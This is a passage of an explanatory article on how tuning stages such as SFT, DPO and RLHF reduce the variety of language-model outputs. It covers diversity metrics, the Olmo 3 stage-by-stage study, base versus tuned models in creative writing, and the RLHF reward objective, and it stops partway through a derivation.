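The perturbed benchmark, Math-Perturb Hard, alters MATH-500 problems so that a memorised solution template no longer works. The tuned Kimi K2 fell from 94.2% to 76.3%, and the tuned Llama 3 70B from 59.8% to 22.2%. Munjal and colleagues give perturbed scores only for tuned models. The altered problems are harder for all models, so without the base models' scores we can't tell whether tuning made the drop larger.

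The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. The results of Yue and of Chen and their colleagues suggest that the base model would have a small lead with 20 attempts. At 16 attempts on MATH-500, Chen and colleagues' base model was 2.5 points ahead of its GRPO-trained version. The three largest base models in Munjal and colleagues' study have a similar lead of 1.3 to 3.9 points on GSM8K when both versions get eight examples. The 30-point gaps most likely come from how the models were tested. Repeating the test with the same sampling method for both versions would show how much of the gaps remains, but Munjal and colleagues leave that to future work.

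## How much variety does tuning remove, and at which stage?

The loss of rare solutions during reinforcement learning is one example of diversity collapse, or mode collapse, in which a model's answers to the same prompt become less varied. Estimates of how much variety is lost differ a lot, partly because researchers measure different things and partly because "tuning" covers several stages that use different data.

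### Measuring variety

Suppose a model answers the same prompt 16 times. A simple way to measure the variety of its wording is to count the distinct word sequences in the 16 answers. Longer answers contain more of them by chance. Karouzos and colleagues therefore divide the number of distinct sequences, $U$, by the number to expect if all $T$ sequences came at random from a vocabulary of size $V$:

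$$\mathrm{EAD}=\frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

This score is an average over sequences of one to five tokens. Two answers that make the same point in different words count as varied on this measure.

Comparing meanings takes a second neural network, an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors serves as a similarity score. For $K$ answers with vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$, the average distance is

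$$D=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

It is 0 if all the vectors coincide and close to 1 if the answers have nothing in common.

An average distance of 0.12 is hard to picture. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, convert the similarities into an effective number of different answers. They put the similarities into a $K\times K$ matrix, divide every entry by $K$ and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The score is

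$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

If the 16 answers form two groups of eight, with identical answers within each group and zero similarity between the groups, the matrix consists of two 8-by-8 blocks filled with 1/16, and zeros elsewhere. Each block has a single nonzero eigenvalue, $8\times\frac{1}{16}=\frac12$. The sum in the exponent is $\log 2$, so the Vendi score is 2, matching the number of distinct answers. If 15 answers are identical and one is completely different, the score is only 1.26, because the different answer appears only once.

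Real answers to one prompt usually share a topic, which lowers the score. If the two groups of eight had a similarity of 0.6, the score would be 1.65, although a reader would still see two different answers. The score also depends on how the user chooses to measure similarity, so a Vendi score based on embeddings won't reflect differences the embeddings don't capture.

### A collapse blamed on the wrong method

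*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) is an early description of the effect, posted on the forum LessWrong by janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture. It compared OpenAI's base model davinci with a tuned model, text-davinci-002. When asked "Are bugs real?", the base model gave widely varying replies, while the tuned model replied almost every time that there is no one answer to this question. The tuned model also often gave its next token a probability above 99%.

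Two further tests in *Mysteries of mode collapse* suggested that a lower effective temperature did not fully explain the loss of variety. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became nonsense. When janus rewrote part of an answer and let the model continue, the text usually drifted back to the same ending, that it is up to the individual to decide whether bugs are real.

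The post's original title attributed the collapse to RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reported that OpenAI had tuned the model with a "similar but slightly different" method, using the same human feedback data. The method turned out to be supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found that text-davinci-002 had collapsed more than the RLHF models, and that some RLHF models were less predictable than their base models. By janus's account, dozens of people had discussed the model's odd behaviour over several months without questioning the assumption that RLHF was responsible.

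Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with SFT directly. According to a summary in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models trained with RLHF performed better on unfamiliar inputs but produced much less varied output. Shen and colleagues saw something similar in their own RLHF training at ByteDance, where the entropy of the model's answers (a measure of how unpredictable they are) fell continuously.

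Kirk and colleagues found a loss of variety in summaries but no meaningful difference in instruction-following, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026). The baseline in Kirk and colleagues' study was an SFT model, so the comparison can't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

### Following Olmo 3 from stage to stage

By 2026 there were studies blaming SFT, DPO and the reward stage, each on different models and tasks. Karouzos and colleagues looked at all the stages in one family. Their 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 comprise the base model and three lines descended from it:

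- Think, the reasoning model, after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (three checkpoints)
- Instruct, the ordinary chat model, after the same three stages (three checkpoints)
- RL-Zero, a set of six models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction-following or a general mixture

The 15 tasks ranged from summaries, mathematics and code to stories and contested moral questions, and most had 500 prompts. The researchers removed the reasoning text from Think's output before measuring variety. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored, measured by embedding distance and averaged over the tasks.

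| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Instruct's SFT raised variety on 13 of the 15 tasks. It was a second round of SFT, starting from Think's SFT checkpoint, and it raised the share of the base model's variety that remained from 38% to 62%. DPO then removed almost all of the gain.

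Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Think was trained on 2.3 million reasoning traces generated by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from a wider range of sources, including three generations of OpenAI models. The explanation is plausible, but the two lines also differ in their starting point and answer format, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

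Some results differ greatly from the averages. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, DPO increased Instruct's variety by 21% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%. Rewarding correct final answers presumably pushed the model towards one standard method.

The RL-Zero models kept more of their variety (93%), but they also improved much less. They got between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems right on one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. They probably kept their variety in large part because training changed them so little.

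The average Vendi score, which has a maximum of 16, fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished assistants. The table gives the scores for some of the tasks, with the mathematics version of RL-Zero for comparison.

| Task | Base | RL-Zero | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 6.9 | 7.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 5.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
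| Contested questions (PRISM) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Tuning removes the most variety on tasks where the base model's answers varied most. On mathematics it had little to remove, because the base model's 16 answers amounted to only about two distinct ones.

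The low sampling temperature accounts for little of this. At its recommended settings, the base model's average distance was 0.37, compared with 0.32 at the settings used for all the models. (The recommended settings combine a higher temperature with a stricter top-p of 0.7, and these partly cancel out.)

On the story prompts, Think's outputs varied more in wording than the base model's but less in meaning. The score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that tuned models use varied phrasing to express much the same content.

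That is probably right for stories, but the base model's low wording score should be treated with some caution. Base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures, and repetitive text contains few new word sequences. At the recommended settings the base model scored 0.36, so the choice of temperature explains some of the rise. On GSM8K, Think's wording became less varied too, falling from 0.45 to 0.32.

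The researchers also used a classifier that judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another. A score above 1 means contradictions outweigh implications. On the contested questions, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. So Think's answers still contradicted one another fairly often, even though their embeddings had moved close together. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of opinions or just inconsistency.

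### Lost errors and lost alternatives

If a base model gets half its answers wrong, each in a different way, fixing those errors will reduce its variety. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this harmless loss from real narrowing. For tasks where a program can check the answer, they repeated the measurement on correct answers alone and calculated how much of the overall fall in distance remained.

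By the paper's figures, real narrowing accounts for 83% of the loss of variety on IFEval (a test of following exact instructions), 57% to 64% on mathematics, and, on two coding tests, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. The published averages for the final Think model imply higher shares on some of these tasks, about 70% for mathematics and 65% for MBPP. The ranking of the tasks is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

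Another weakness of the method is that it includes a problem only if the model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts, which limits a weak model to the easier problems. The base model solved few HumanEval problems, so the averages for the base and tuned models cover rather different sets of problems.

Embeddings made for ordinary prose may also be a poor way to compare programs. Measured by program structure instead, the average distance between correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think. This suggests that tuned models do lose some alternative ways of solving coding problems.

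When a model's answers vary less, a user gains less from sampling several and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, this majority vote raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's by only 0.4 points. Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison needs models of equal accuracy. On the algebra problems, the mathematics version of RL-Zero and a version of Think with its reasoning switched off were both right about 49% of the time. Majority voting added 15 points for RL-Zero and 7 for this version of Think, and RL-Zero's correct answers were about twice as varied.

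Voting only helps when the right answer is the most common one. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions, it slightly lowered every model's accuracy. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to models converging confidently on the misconception. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the base model also lost 1.4 points.

The tuned models were still far better for most uses, though tuning may not help much when someone wants many different answers. On GSM8K, Think's single answers beat the base model's majority vote by 13 points. With GPT-4.1 mini as judge, both assistants' stories beat the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, although a language model's judgment is weak evidence of literary quality. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, the score rose from −2.0 for the base model to 6.1 for Instruct.

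### Does the reasoning format cause the loss?

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, which might itself make its answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer at once. On most tasks the answers stayed just as similar. On GSM8K, the average distance between answers was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without, while accuracy dropped from 93% to 75%. On the contested questions, the distance rose only from 0.091 to 0.102.

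Their results for summaries don't fit their conclusion that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that no task showed a recovery. The table gives the average embedding distance for the three summarisation tasks.

| Task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (Reddit posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| XSum (news) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

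On TL;DR, switching off the reasoning restored most of the lost variety, but the summaries also became much worse. On CNN/DailyMail, the rate at which the judge preferred Think's summary to the reference summary fell from 98% to 50%. Some of the regained variety may therefore be different ways of writing a poor summary. It is hard to say how much is useful without a reliable check on which summaries are acceptable.

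### The training data and the size of the model

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested whether narrow data produces a narrow model while keeping everything else the same. They fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter base model on equal-sized sets of about 200,000 short synthetic stories. One set covered 5 topics evenly, another 14 and another 48. The variety of topics in the model's own stories rose and fell with the variety in the training set. The same happened when they varied the number of personas. This supports the explanation that Karouzos and colleagues gave for Think.

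If SFT copies the variety of its data, varied data should also be able to restore what a model has lost. Skobelev and colleagues tested this with opinion surveys, which record how often real people choose each answer. Their measure is the probability that two independent answers to a question are the same:

$$C(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)^2$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the share of answer $a$. Suppose people split 50%, 30% and 20% over three options, and a model splits 90%, 5% and 5%. Two people agree with probability 0.38, and two answers from the model agree with probability 0.815. The ratio, $R$, is about 2.1. A ratio above 1 means that the model is less varied than the people it is supposed to represent, and a ratio below 1 means that it is more varied.

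Researchers fine-tuned four small Gemma and Qwen models on answers from three large surveys, telling the model each respondent's demographic group. Before this training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth had one close to 1. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

A similar experiment on programming problems compared the structure of the models' Python programs with that of accepted human solutions. Before they were fine-tuned on human solutions, the Gemma models were too uniform and the Qwen models too varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. The fine-tuning moved all four models' ratios closer to 1.

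Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how wrong a well-fitted model's variety can be. If $p$ is the distribution of human answers and $q$ the model's, then

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the two probabilities of a match can differ by at most 0.1. SFT reduces this divergence when it fits the data well. With too few examples, SFT may not reduce it, and variety can worsen before it improves. The one model that started near the human level on the surveys reached a ratio of 2.2 on one survey early in training, then recovered.

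These results are consistent with the 62% loss in Olmo 3, because in both cases SFT moved the model towards the variety in its training data. A survey contains many people's conflicting answers to the same question, while data for training an assistant often contains one answer per prompt, and Think's came from only two teacher models. This also helps to explain why a broader second round of SFT raised Instruct's variety. However, all four models in the survey and programming experiments had already been through instruction tuning (the paper calls them "base models" because they were the starting point). The experiments therefore show that SFT can correct a tuned model's variety, but don't directly show what it does to an untuned model.

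The effect of tuning on variety also depends on model size. Springer and colleagues compared matched pairs of base and tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on stories that begin "Once upon a time". Another language model labelled each story's genre, location, main character and five other attributes, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels to measure variety. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, as one might expect since they can draw on more knowledge. But among tuned models, variety fell as size increased, a pattern the benchmark NoveltyBench had reported first.

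Asking the tuned models to brainstorm before writing, or to produce several stories at once, increased variety but did not close the gap. Variety still declined with model size, except that the Llama models stayed roughly level when they wrote several stories at once.

Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models fit the narrow tuning data more closely. In their own training runs, variety was lower when models fit that data better and when they were tuned on more examples. However, the Qwen and Llama assistants had been through preference training as well as SFT, so comparing them with their base models can't show which stage causes the decline in variety with size.

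The small models that Springer and colleagues trained with SFT alone show a less clear pattern. At 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters, the base models scored 8.24, 8.47 and 8.56 on the entropy measure, and the tuned versions scored 6.86, 6.64 and 6.88. The gap grew and then shrank a little, while the tuned models' variety stayed roughly flat. The effect may require larger models or a preference stage. The evidence that tuned models lose variety as they get larger comes mainly from two model families and one kind of story.

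### Variety within a model and between models

Switching from a repetitive assistant to another helps only if the two give different answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 tuned models on 279 open-ended questions, with at least 30 answers from each model to each question. Its 25 measures covered meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style.

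The average embedding distance was 0.10 between two answers from the same model, 0.18 between two from different models, and 0.90 between two drawn at random from all questions and models. By this measure, switching to another model adds little variety. Models differed much more in how they opened their answers, where the corresponding distances were 0.07, 0.32 and 0.36. Each model's own openings varied little, but two models' openings were almost as different as those of unrelated answers.

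This qualifies the finding that wording stays varied. A model can use many distinct word sequences and still give every answer the same kind of opening, similar headings and a similar length. A count of word sequences will mostly miss these similarities.

Qiu and colleagues also checked the embedding measure against human judgement. Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Whole-answer embeddings correlated only 0.42 with the ratings for meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, gave a correlation of 0.61. The embeddings correlated 0.14 with the ratings for form, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

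The large losses in Olmo 3 are therefore mainly losses of variety in broad content, as one type of embedding measures it. Two answers that cover the same theme with different facts or examples may still get almost the same vector. A sentence-level measure could well show a smaller loss, or at least a different one.

Whether models have grown more alike over time depends on the measure. Among open models released from 2024 to 2026, the embedding distance between different models fell by 10%, while the sentence-level distance rose by 9.6%. Overall, the distance between models rose on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. Individual models became more repetitive, with the distance between a model's own answers falling on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. The models also changed in size and architecture over those years, so these trends can't be attributed to tuning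 alone.

Qiu and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 at matching stages to see where the similarity between models arises. The embedding distance between the two was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. DPO thus brought the models' content closer together, much as it narrowed Instruct's own answers. But their openings, closings and use of headings began to differ during SFT and differed more by the end of RLVR. The two models share a developer and some training data, so the content of unrelated models might converge less.

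## Is the base model the better creative writer?

Variety among a model's answers is only part of what people mean by creativity. Researchers usually define creativity as novelty and value together. Random words are novel but have no value, while a competent greetings-card verse has some value but little novelty. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, take this definition from a 2012 paper by Runco and Jaeger and note that any test of a preference for novelty must therefore hold value fixed.

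The diversity scores in the previous section compare a model's answers with one another, so they don't directly measure novelty or value. A model that wrote the same superb poem 16 times would get the lowest possible score, while one that wrote 16 different clichéd poems could score well. A poem's originality depends on how it compares with what its readers have seen before. Readers' preference is separate from originality, because someone can recognise a poem as original and still prefer another.

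### A poetry contest

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared poems from the base model Llama 3.1 70B and two tuned versions of it, Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct and the Allen Institute's Tülu 3. They asked each model for a four-line poem on one of four everyday topics (coffee, sleep, weather or smartphones) and kept sampling until they had 20 poems of the right length. They then picked five poems at random from each model, and people judged the 15 poems in a contest. The paper also reports that base models do better at random numbers and at games that reward unpredictability.

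Crowd workers compared two poems at a time. In separate tasks, they chose which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred, so that one answer would not influence another. Three questions on four topics made 12 contests of 60 comparisons each, or 720 in total. West and Potts turned the comparisons into rankings with a variant of the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows how many of the four contests each model won on each question.

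| Model | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Workers ranked a poem by the base model most original in every contest, but the model's poems had the worst median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15. On average across the contests, a poem's preference rank had a correlation of 0.34 with its pleasantness rank and −0.08 with its originality rank, so how much workers liked a poem was almost unrelated to how original they found it.

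Two poems about coffee illustrate the split between originality and pleasantness. The base model's poem, which won for originality, begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine, / Dance through my receptors within." Llama Instruct's poem, which won for pleasantness, begins "Rich aroma fills the air / As morning dawns, with coffee's care".

All five of Llama Instruct's coffee poems contain the words "Lifting fog", and all five of its sleep poems begin with "Softly". This repetition may have lowered its originality ratings, since a worker seeing a phrase for the third time is less likely to call it original than one seeing it for the first. Tülu 3's poems repeated one another less and still won no originality contest, so repetition is probably not the whole explanation.

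The ratings may also reflect how a poem differs from its rivals more than how it differs from poetry in general. The base model's winning sleep poem opens with "Sweet sleep, how soothing is thy receding power", a style that was already familiar two centuries ago. A base model can imitate or repeat a poem from its training data, and a crowd worker who doesn't know the source would have no reason to mark it down.

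Four topics make a small sample. If all 15 poems in a contest were equally good, the base model would have a one-in-three chance of winning it and a 1-in-81 chance of winning all four, so its originality result is unlikely to be luck. The other two columns are weaker evidence. A model with no disadvantage would win none of the four pleasantness contests about 20% of the time, and one win for preference is close to the 1.3 expected by chance. Each poem also took part in only eight comparisons on average, so its exact rank is uncertain. The median rank is better evidence that people liked the base model's poems less, because it draws on all 20 of them.

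The contest format favours a model whose work is uneven. Suppose five tuned poems each score 6 out of 10, while five base poems score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9. The base model wins because its best poem scores 9, even though its average is only 4.6. West and Potts chose this format on the grounds that people usually judge art by its best examples. That is reasonable for a poet who will publish one poem and throw away the rest, but someone who asks for a single poem gets a typical one. We can't tell from the number of wins whether the base model's typical poem is also more original.

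### Measuring surprise in a single story

Human ratings are expensive, so some researchers use a second language model to measure how conventional a piece of writing is. If the second model can easily predict each next token, the piece probably follows familiar patterns. A story's average surprise is the mean of $-\log p$ over its tokens, where $p$ is the probability the second model gives each token based on the preceding ones. Pretraining minimises the same quantity, using the probabilities of the model being trained. Unlike the diversity scores, this measure needs only one story.

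Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through tuning, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, an assistant built on Mistral 7B. Each checkpoint wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, and the base model of the other family scored them for surprise. Zephyr's average surprise fell from 2.105 before tuning to 1.581 after SFT, which means the typical token's probability rose from about 12% to 21%. The tuned OLMo 2 checkpoints wrote stories that were 7% to 9% less surprising than the base model's. In both families, almost all of the drop happened during SFT, and DPO did not reduce surprise further.

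*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports a related result for 11 model families. In 18 of 22 comparisons, the gap in surprise between professional writers' stories and the model's own was wider for the tuned model than for its base model. By two other measures, the gap was wider for the tuned model in only 14 and 12 of the 22.

So tuned models' stories are more conventional individually, as well as more similar to each other. But surprise scores, like the originality contests, measure novelty and not value, because a sentence can score high either for a fresh image or for making no sense.

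### The case for the tuned model

Automatic judges overwhelmingly favour tuned models on value, as in the 97% win rate for the tuned Olmo 3 models' stories. Karouzos and colleagues treat that result as background rather than primary evidence.

Tuning might give a judge the same preference for predictable writing that it gives a writer. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by having every checkpoint judge pairs of stories from the other family. When they asked which story was better, tuning did not raise any judge's preference for the more predictable story by even one percentage point. Their data could not rule out a rise of about five points for the pairs that differed most. If larger judges behave the same way, even a five-point rise would be far too small to explain a 97% win rate. Tuning did make the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order of the two stories.

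Before trusting a judge, the researchers checked whether it would choose a story over the same words in random order. Every judge passed when asked which text was better, but when asked which was more creative, the two base models passed and every tuned judge failed. Zephyr's SFT checkpoint chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Stronger models may well avoid this mistake, but an automatic score for "creativity" needs such a check before anyone relies on it.

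Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) make an argument for tuning in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They point out that variety is of little use if most of the output is unusable, and they propose measuring *effective semantic diversity*, the variety among outputs that are good enough.

They begin with programs, because a computer can check both quality and meaning. Each of 108 tasks describes an input, such as a list of four-number tuples, and leaves the model free to decide what to compute from it. The measurement then has four steps:

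1. Generate $K=32$ programs for the task.
2. Run each program on a fixed set of test inputs, and reject it if it crashes or returns nothing.
3. Treat two working programs as the same if their outputs agree on every test input, however differently the code is written.
4. Count the distinct working programs and divide by $K$.

Suppose 6 of a base model's 32 programs work and all 6 are different. It scores 6/32, or 0.19. If 24 of the tuned model's 32 programs work but only 12 of those are distinct, it scores 12/32, or 0.38. Half of the tuned model's working programs are duplicates, but the user still gets twice as many usable ideas as from the base model.

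For most comparisons, Shypula and colleagues replace the last step with the share of pairs that differ. The published version of this score is flawed because it counts a working program and a failed one as different. If 16 programs crash and the other 16 are identical, the score is 0.52, although the model produced only one distinct working program. A higher score may therefore just mean that more programs ran.

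The version for stories avoids this flaw. A language model, again GPT-4.1 mini, gives each story $g$ a quality score $V(g)$ between 0 and 1, and gives each pair of stories a similarity score between 0 and 1. The distance between two stories is

$$d(g,g')=V(g)\,V(g')\,\big(1-\mathrm{Sim}(g,g')\big)$$

and a model's score is the average over pairs. If a base model's stories have a quality of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.2, the distance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.07. A tuned model with a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.7 gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.19.

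Shypula and colleagues applied this to 100 story prompts, using Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models at two sizes each. The table compares the base models with their tuned versions using effect sizes (Cohen's $d$), which give the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Researchers usually call an effect above 0.8 large.

| Tuned version | Quality | Variety, ignoring quality | Variety, weighted by quality |
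|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +2.19 | −2.61 | +1.66 |
| DPO | +1.51 | −4.27 | +0.89 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4.88 | −5.68 | +3.91 |

The same stories count as much less or much more varied, depending on whether the measure includes quality. Results for programs were similar, with an effect of +1.34 on effective diversity across all the tuned models.

This is a good reason not to treat every loss of variety as a loss to the user, but the result for stories depends heavily on the formula. Quality enters the formula twice, so doubling the quality of every story multiplies the score by four, while halving the similarity from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the score by only a third. The formula also has no real threshold, since a poor story still counts a little. A single language model produces both the quality and similarity scores. A reader who cares more about new ideas than polish could reasonably choose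 different weights and get a different winner.

The number of attempts also matters. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at programs that worked, models with preference training (DPO or reinforcement learning) produced more duplicates than SFT models. The preference-trained models' advantage came from writing more working programs. A high success rate is less important to someone who can generate thousands of programs and test them automatically, so a more varied model could eventually supply more distinct working programs. The pass@k results show the same tradeoff. It is less attractive for stories, because a person has to read the failures.

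### The same metaphor from every model

Jiang, Chai and colleagues reported in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), before Qiu and colleagues compared models with one another, that different models often give nearly the same answers. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, selected 100 and sampled 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

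The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. When plotted in two dimensions, the answers from all 25 models formed two groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the evidence by having a language model label what time was compared to in 2,150 of the original study's answers, which came from 43 models. A river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, and the rest were scattered over many other images. In their own sample of 750 answers from 15 newer models, the river's share was 80.5%. Time was also an unusually favourable example, because individual models repeated themselves more on it than on any of the other 11 topics they tried.

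Their more general objection is to the baseline, the similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues give for answers to different requests. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and that 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So models do converge, but much less than a comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

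Neither study shows that tuning is the cause. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the repetition comes from pretraining data, alignment, memorisation or contamination, and their experiment did not compare matched pairs. The river is also a very old human metaphor for time. As Schaeffer and colleagues note, a model that mostly writes about rivers might have collapsed, or it might be reproducing what people write. They tried to collect human answers for comparison but did not use them because they suspected that most came from language models. Asking base models for the same metaphor and counting the answers that use a river would be an easier way to find out what tuning contributes.

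### Human evaluations since the contest

No human evaluation of fiction or poetry from 2026 appears to include a base model writing on its own. One reason is that base models tend not to follow instructions, which is why *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), which covers creative writing among other kinds of text, leaves them out. That is sensible for a study of assistants, but it means that no larger study has yet followed up on the poetry contest.

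Recent studies of tuned models show that readers can notice their habits and that researchers can change them. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five native speakers studying Korean literature ranked 40 sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human work. Each set had a human poem, an ordinary GPT-5.2 poem and a GPT-5.2 poem written with extra guidance on form. On a scale where 80 would mean first place every time, the human poems averaged 48.8, the guided poems 45.0 and the ordinary GPT-5.2 poems 26.2. The evaluators agreed only moderately, and the test did not show that the guided poems were as good as the human ones, but it suggests that some of a tuned model's weakness lies in its default style.

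Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *CreativityNeuro* of a trade-off between novelty and usefulness. They strengthened the weights that six tuned models use more for creative prompts than for ordinary ones, then asked the models for unusual uses of everyday objects. Ratings rose by an average of 0.36 standard deviations for originality and 0.43 for surprise, while ratings for usefulness fell. The unmodified models' answers also showed this trade-off. The full study had 720 raters across two tasks and also tested a rival method.

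The closest thing to a newer human test of base-model writing is a test of a base model combined with a tuned one, in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The paper first compares Llama 3 8B with its tuned version on open-ended requests. Ten answers from the base model contained 8.13 distinct ideas on average, compared with 2.58 for the tuned model. But a reward model scored the base model's answers 1.28 on average and the tuned model's 7.62.

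They then built a system that switches between the two models from word to word, and had four expert annotators compare its answers with the tuned model's. The annotators judged the system's answers more creative for 79.6% of the prompts in one set and 61.8% in another. They also rated its quality higher on a five-point scale, at 4.04 against 2.83 for the first set and 3.83 against 3.44 for the second.

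This suggests that a base model can contribute something readers value, provided a tuned model keeps the text in order. However, the tuned model may not have been at its best. Its average reward in the human test was 5.93, well below the 7.62 in the first comparison, perhaps because the researchers matched the two systems on automatic quality scores. The annotators also never rated the base model's unmixed answers.

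### Which model suits which task

The tuned model is the better choice for someone who wants one poem or story that does what they asked. Its typical output is more coherent and pleasant, and there is no good evidence that most readers would give up those qualities for more originality. It is also the safer choice for someone who wants a few usable alternatives, although these may be variations on one idea.

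A base model suits a writer who wants raw material and doesn't mind discarding most of it. Its ideas vary more, its phrasing is less predictable, and readers found its best poems more original than anything the tuned models wrote. If, for example, one poem in 50 is worth keeping, a writer has to read about 35 for an even chance of finding one. A better prompt might improve those odds, since West and Potts gave the base model only a short instruction and no example poems.

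## Why do tuned models settle on bland answers?

Researchers have blamed bland answers on the reward objective, the tastes of the people who rate responses, the examples and chat format that developers use in supervised fine-tuning, and small groups of stories in the tuning data. These causes can act together, and evidence for one often fits another.

### What the reward objective favours

RLHF maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a single prompt, the best possible distribution over answers is

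$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rewrite the objective in terms of $\pi^*$:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ depends only on the reference model and the rewards, so training can't change it. A KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is largest when the last term is zero, which happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

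Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another gives the odds between them:

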